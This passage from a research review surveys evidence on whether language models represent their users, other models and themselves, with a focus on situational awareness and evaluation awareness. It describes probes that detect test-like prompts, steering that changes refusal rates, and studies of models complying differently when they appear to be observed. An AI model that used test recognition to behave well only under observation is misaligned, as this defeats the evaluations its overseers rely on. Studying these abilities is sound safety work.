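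Kwon trained a linear probe on the model's activity just before its reply and tested it on phrasings that weren't in the probe's training data. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the probe identified the sender's intent with 74% accuracy at layer 6 and 100% at layer 24. A classifier that used only the words in the message scored 48%. The probe also reached 100% in five other models and 99% in the base versions of two models, so those base models had learned to represent the difference in intent by predicting text.

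A probe could succeed here just by detecting that someone had made a request. Kwon therefore tested messages in which both senders made a request, either for praise or for criticism, and the probes still scored 90–100%. In a harder version, the sender never stated a preference but mentioned, for example, that the object was a birthday present or part of a portfolio. The probes scored 87–95%, but the classifier that used only words reached 65%, so part of the result may come from wording.

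Three of the six models often failed to act on this information. When the sender wanted recognition, they avoided offering unwanted feedback only 57–65% of the time, compared with 82–93% for the other three. Kwon then steered the three weaker models towards recognition, which raised their rates to 85–98%. Three people also judged a sample of one model's replies without knowing which came from steering. By their majority vote, the rate rose from 71% to 100%.

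Differences in what each stage of training rewards may explain why a model can represent an intent without acting on it. Predicting text rewards a model for distinguishing someone proud of what they made from someone who wants criticism, because people reply to them differently. Later training as an assistant may reward offering help so often that the model does it even when nobody wants it. Kwon didn't test this explanation, but notes that models may differ in how readily they offer feedback.

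The steering results don't show that the models would have used exactly what the probe detected. Steering with the average difference between the two kinds of message at layer 24, where the probe worked best, didn't improve the replies. Kwon had to search for a layer where steering worked and changed how the direction was calculated. At the strength that improved the replies, steering could also make a model withhold feedback from someone who had explicitly asked for it.

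## From representing others to situational awareness

The senders in Kwon's experiment address their messages to the model. A model can represent that a sender is proud of a birdhouse without representing that the message has reached a language model, or that a researcher wrote it as a test. Knowing those two things would be part of situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances, and its ability to use that knowledge.

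### Definitions

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, proposed three conditions. A model is situationally aware if

1. it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it;
2. it can recognise which of these stages it is in;
3. its knowledge is self-locating, which means that it applies the knowledge to itself.

In one thought experiment about self-locating knowledge, Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia. If he reads in an article that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine, he learns a fact about Brad Pitt, but he won't look for the medicine until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt.

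A formal version of the third condition defines it by behaviour. If a model's knowledge of its situation implies that answer ŷ to prompt x would earn the highest reward R, the model gives that answer:

knows(argmax R(y | x) = ŷ) ⇒ output(x) = ŷ

This version requires a model both to know something and to act on it. A model that recognised a test but did not exploit it would fail the condition, so it is better to measure knowledge and action separately.

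In 2024 Laine and colleagues turned the idea into a benchmark, the Situational Awareness Dataset. According to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), it has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories and tests models by having them answer questions and follow instructions. In one category, models must judge whether a short text comes from a test or from real use. This ability is called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) traces the first report of it to Claude 3 Opus, which wrote during a retrieval task in 2024 that someone might have inserted an odd sentence as a joke or to test its attention.

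### The argument in steps

The argument that modelling people leads to situational awareness has four steps.

1. *The writer.* Prediction rewards a model for representing whoever produced the data, as Andreas argues for text.
2. *The reader.* The same machinery can represent whoever will read or grade the text, because people write differently for different readers. A letter to a child uses shorter words than a letter to a bank.
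3. *The model itself.* The model represents itself as a participant, for instance as the language model whose answers someone is grading.
4. *Action.* This knowledge changes what the model does.

Log loss directly rewards a model for representing writers and readers, but does little to reward it for representing itself. Most people who wrote the training documents didn't know which network would later train on them. So once a model has used everything in the text, knowing that it is the network making the prediction usually can't improve its prediction of the next word.

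Berglund and colleagues suggest some exceptions. Suppose engineers remove every document that shares a run of 2,000 tokens with another, and the training data include a paper describing this filter. If the current document has matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens, the next token must differ. A model could work this out by recognising that the paper describes its own training data. The data may also contain text by similar models, and a model might predict that text more easily by drawing on its own workings.

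Berglund and colleagues call this discussion speculative and point out that a model might learn the filter's effect from many examples before it could benefit from the paper. Assistant training gives a more direct incentive because it rewards accurate statements about the model itself.

### Age, gender and education

The reader of a chatbot's reply is usually the person who wrote the previous message. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues looked for a representation of this person in Llama-2-Chat-13B. They trained linear probes on the model's activity to identify the user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status. For each attribute, they used 2,400 to 4,500 synthetic conversations in which a language model played a user of a given age, gender and so on. The probes were right 94–98% of the time.

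Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of this accuracy the wording alone could explain. He trained classifiers on the same conversations using only short sequences of letters and words, without a language model.

| Attribute | Guessing | Probe on the model | Wording of the whole conversation | Wording of the user's messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
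| Education | 33% | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 96% | 95% |

Every probe's accuracy was within the margin of error of the accuracy achieved using wording. Some of the cues came from the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the classifiers on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations by Llama-2-Chat, their accuracy dropped to between 76% and 90%.

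The probe scores therefore can't establish that the model represents its user. Garg notes that they can't rule it out either, because the conversations were written to reveal the attribute. In Garg's comparison, probes that detect whether a statement is true did far better than a wording classifier. The classifier, trained on statements about which number is larger and tested on Spanish–English translations, scored 49%, no better than guessing, while the probes scored 97% in published results.

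A fairer test of a user model would use clues that require background knowledge to interpret. If a user mentions voting for Kennedy in 1960, a model that has learned the minimum voting age can infer that she is old. A classifier trained on letter sequences can't do this unless similar messages appear in its training data.

Later studies have extended the probing to other models and attributes. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports probes that identified users' demographic groups with 100% accuracy from their introductions, some of which did not state the group. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) covers 13 attributes in three open models and compares its steering with steering along random directions. High accuracy in such studies needs to be compared with what the wording alone can predict. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this by comparing its probes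 for a text's authorship with four baselines computed from the text.

Kwon's probes, which clearly beat a classifier using only words, are better evidence that models represent something about the person they are answering. But that person both wrote the message and will read the reply, and a model could represent her as the writer without representing how she will react to the reply.

### Writing the user's next message

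Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, tested whether models anticipate the reader's reaction. A model answered a question, then continued the conversation in the user's role. Another language model judged whether the new message was a genuine follow-up, meaning that it reacted to something specific in the conversation.

They tested 11 open models. The models rarely produced genuine follow-ups when they always chose the most probable next token. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 41.6% for the smallest model to 96.8% for the largest, but five of the eight models produced no genuine follow-ups on those problems. Models often repeated the original question or kept writing as the assistant instead of reacting.

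When the researchers sampled tokens from the model's probabilities, Qwen3.5-27B produced genuine follow-ups 22% of the time on GSM8K and 35.9% of the time on a set of difficult science questions. Larger models didn't consistently do better. On an instruction-following test, the smallest model reached 27.7% and the largest 43.7%, but a model with 9 billion weights reached 36%.

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that some models have a latent awareness of the interaction, even though their most probable output doesn't show it. Two controls support this. Cutting off the end of an answer made some models much more likely to react, for example by asking the assistant to finish. Adding a question such as "What do you think?" to a poem led one model to complain, as the user, that the poem was shorter than requested.

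The low rates are harder to interpret because the test counts a new question as a failure, though a real user who has just received a correct answer may well move on to another problem. The test also measures what a model writes in the user's role, not what it represents while writing the answer. A model could predict a user's disappointment internally but still score low because it has had little training in writing as a user.

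### Recognising another model

The reader may also be another language model. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested what they call interlocutor awareness, a model's ability to tell who it is dealing with. Models from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families read responses, including mathematical solutions, summaries and answers to political questions, and chose which family had produced each one.

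Models were best at recognising their own family, and many were right more than 90% of the time when the response came from it. But a model could achieve this by naming its own family whenever it was unsure. On mathematics, GPT models had an F1 score of 0.37 for recognising their own family. If a fifth of the responses came from each family, a model that always named its own would score

F1 = 2 × (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 + 1) = 0.33

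This result is therefore weak evidence that GPT models recognise their own style.

Models identified another model's family correctly 33.8% of the time when that model was released early enough for its text to have entered their training data, and 14.9% of the time when it was newer. Guessing among the five families would give 20%. This suggests that the models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, recognised others mainly because they had trained on text by or about them.

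Choi and colleagues also told some models whom they were writing for. When one model explained a mathematics problem to another, telling the explainer the recipient's name raised the accuracy of weaker recipients by up to 10%. Models can therefore use facts they are given about a reader, even if they can't identify the reader themselves.

### Telling a test from real use

A model also begins to recognise tests by recognising a kind of text. An exam question and a casual request lead to different continuations, so training a model to predict text rewards it for telling them apart. The model can do this without representing that anyone is testing it.

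Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the distinction inside six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, each with one version about talking to a real user and one about talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference in the model's activity between the two versions gave a direction:

v = average of h(real user) − h(AI evaluator)

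They then measured how far the activity lay along this direction for other prompts, taken from real chatbot conversations and an honesty benchmark. In every model, the best layer separated the two sources with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that the measure ranks a random benchmark prompt as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The researchers compared successive training stages of two models in the Olmo 3 family. The base models already partly separated tests from real use. Separation improved after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and then stayed about the same. The direction also changed during fine-tuning. Its cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) between the base and fine-tuned versions was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. Between later versions, the similarity was at least 0.998.

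The models rarely mentioned being tested. Another language model classified 0.5% of the smaller base model's answers as showing at least a weak sign of this, and 3.7% after supervised fine-tuning. For the larger model, the share rose from 0.9% to 3.4%, and to 6.1% after training in step-by-step reasoning. Measuring from a model's activity whether a prompt looked like a test did little to predict whether the model would mention one. But steering the activity towards the evaluation side of the direction made such remarks more common, so the direction can influence what a model writes.

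### Format or context?

Benchmark questions look different from real conversations, so a model that seems to recognize a test may be detecting only the format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested this on open models with up to 32 billion weights. They first asked 37 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

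A second set of prompts varied format and context independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best model's AUROC on this set was 0.622. AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508 for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and from 0.644 to 0.491 for a Llama 3.1 model, evidently because both had relied on format.

The models' internal activity was more robust to rewording than their answers. When Nayan and colleagues rewrote questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a probe trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98, while the Gemma model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. The probe therefore doesn't depend on exact wording. But the rewrites kept the same topics, so the probe could still rely on topic if tests and real requests differ in that respect.

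*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that, among small models, larger ones rely less on format and more on context. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives reason for caution about directions like the one Heidari and colleagues used. It tested ten probes on a model that outputs a marker as a sign of evaluation awareness. Probes based on contrasting prompts predicted the marker about as well as guessing, with median scores of 0.45 to 0.56. The best of the ten reached 0.661.

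Even a probe that identified context perfectly would not test the third condition of the 2023 definition. The models in Nayan and colleagues' first experiment judged transcripts, so they could succeed by classifying someone else's conversation. Researchers could test whether a model represents itself as the one being tested by showing it, during an ordinary conversation, a transcript of another model's test. A direction that represents "I am being tested" should respond less to this transcript than to a real test, while one that represents "this text is a test" should respond equally to both.

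### Knowing what one doesn't know

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) gave models a role in the story. In a text-based game, the model and three other players watch objects go into containers in a room, and players come and go. At the end, the game announces which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the player answers, the model can ask another player what is in the container, tell another player what is in it, or pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point.

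In one kind of scenario, a teammate must answer but was outside when someone swapped the contents, so the model should tell the teammate about the swap. In another, the model must answer but left the room while others stayed behind. The contents may have changed, so the model should ask its teammate.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When choosing an action without written reasoning, recent models matched people at judging what a teammate knew, but no model did much better than guessing at recognising its own possible ignorance. Success on this task didn't correlate with success on any other. With written reasoning, several recent models reached the human level.

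Two controls used smaller groups of models. In the first, replacing the story with a list of what each player knew or believed raised accuracy on the task about the model's own knowledge from 53.2% to 91.9%, so the models understood the rules. In the second, six models answered direct questions about the original stories. They were right 95.0% of the time about the teammate's knowledge but only 61.5% of the time about their own.

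The game's scoring may account for some of the failures. A player that asks is sure to earn the point but loses half of it, for a net gain of 0.5. Passing earns p points on average, where p is the probability that nothing has changed. A player that thinks the contents are probably the same should therefore pass, even if it knows it can't be sure. The scoring doesn't explain the poor answers to direct questions, which didn't involve points.

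The two tasks also differ in that the story describes the swap that the teammate missed, but it can't describe a change that the model itself missed. The models may therefore have trouble considering unseen events in general, rather than representing themselves in particular. Ackerman could distinguish these explanations with stories that don't reveal what happens after a teammate leaves. If models recognised that the teammate might be out of date but still didn't recognise their own ignorance, their trouble would be with representing themselves.

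In either case, the result counts against a simple version of the argument, because a model can track what others know and still fail to apply the same reasoning to the player called "you".

### Acting on the situation

To exploit a test, a model may need to recall facts about it that the prompt doesn't mention. Berglund and colleagues tested a simplified form of this ability. They fine-tuned models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA families on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. The descriptions included statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" but no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then asked the models how Pangolin would answer an English question.

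Repeating the same chatbot descriptions in training left accuracy near zero. Rewording each description in 300 ways raised accuracy, and larger models did better. The models also had some success when they had to combine two facts, such as that the company Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. These experiments show that a model can turn facts from its training into behaviour. They don't show self-location, because the models imitated several fictitious chatbots and nothing identified any of these chatbots as the model itself.

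Nayan and colleagues measured whether signs of a test change how models respond to harmful requests. Across 35 models, the average compliance rate was 18.0% for the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt warned that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. On average, then, the models did not comply more when told the situation was real, as we would expect from a model that behaved well only under observation and believed the prompt.

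Their steering experiment also contradicts that simple picture. Steering a Llama 3.1 model towards "real use" made it more likely to refuse harmful requests, and steering it towards "evaluation" made it less likely. Steering along random directions had no such effect, so the model evidently used something along this direction, though perhaps not as a cue to behave well for graders.

Only some models behave differently when they appear to be observed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a compliance gap of more than 1%. A model can also receive false information about its situation. Anthropic describes cybersecurity tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

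### Sound, motion and video

The experiments on sound, motion and video in the earlier sections did not test for situational awareness, so they provide no evidence that a sensory target produces it. The person detectors in those networks respond to people in the data, and no experiment linked the detectors to information about the network itself.

The targets also give little reason to expect a network to represent information about itself. Representing that it is a network doesn't help it predict the murmur in a café. Estimating camera movement comes a little closer to requiring such information, because the network has to represent how the observer moved, but that observer is the camera that recorded the footage, not the network.

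A network trained on enough video could in principle learn about AI from lectures and screen recordings, but it would learn largely from the words in them. It might also distinguish a physics benchmark's animations from home videos. That would be a visual equivalent of detecting a test's format, and it wouldn't show that the network represented itself as the thing being tested.

The case might be different for a network that controls a robot and predicts what its camera will record next. The network's actions change what the camera records, so representing the robot's body and position would improve its predictions. Even that representation would fall well short of the 2023 definition of situational awareness, which requires knowledge of how developers train and test models.

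### What does most of the work?

On one view, modelling people is a step towards situational awareness. A test involves someone who wants to find something out, so a model that can represent such a person has part of what it needs to recognise a test. Base models already represent some of what the sender of a message wants, and they partly distinguish tests from real use. They have also learned to keep one person's version of the facts separate from another's. A model needs this ability to represent that its own information may be out of date.

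The other view is that situational awareness comes mostly from assistant training and from facts about AI in the training text. Berglund and colleagues' first condition requires a great deal of knowledge about AI, which stories about people can't supply. Nayan and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the AUROC for detecting tests by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports that the chat template, the set of markers that separates the turns of a conversation, switches how a model refers to itself, and that steering can reproduce the effect. Ackerman's results also fit this view, since a general ability to model minds should have helped a model represent its own.

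Instruction tuning may improve detection less than the results suggest, because Nayan and colleagues measured detection by asking questions, and an instruction-tuned model is better at answering questions of any kind. Fine-tuning may partly let a model use a distinction it had already learned. The base models' results don't establish the first view either, because their training text probably included benchmarks, chatbot conversations and articles about AI.

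The evidence so far favours the second view for a model's knowledge that it is a language model being tested. The first view remains plausible for the more general abilities that this knowledge draws on. Researchers could test it by disabling the divergence heads that Sahin and colleagues found, which signal that a belief or a photograph is out of date. If the model then became worse at recognising its own ignorance in Ackerman's game with written reasoning, but not at recalling facts about AI, recognising its own ignorance would share machinery with representing other people's beliefs. If only its answers about other people became worse, the two abilities would not share that machinery.
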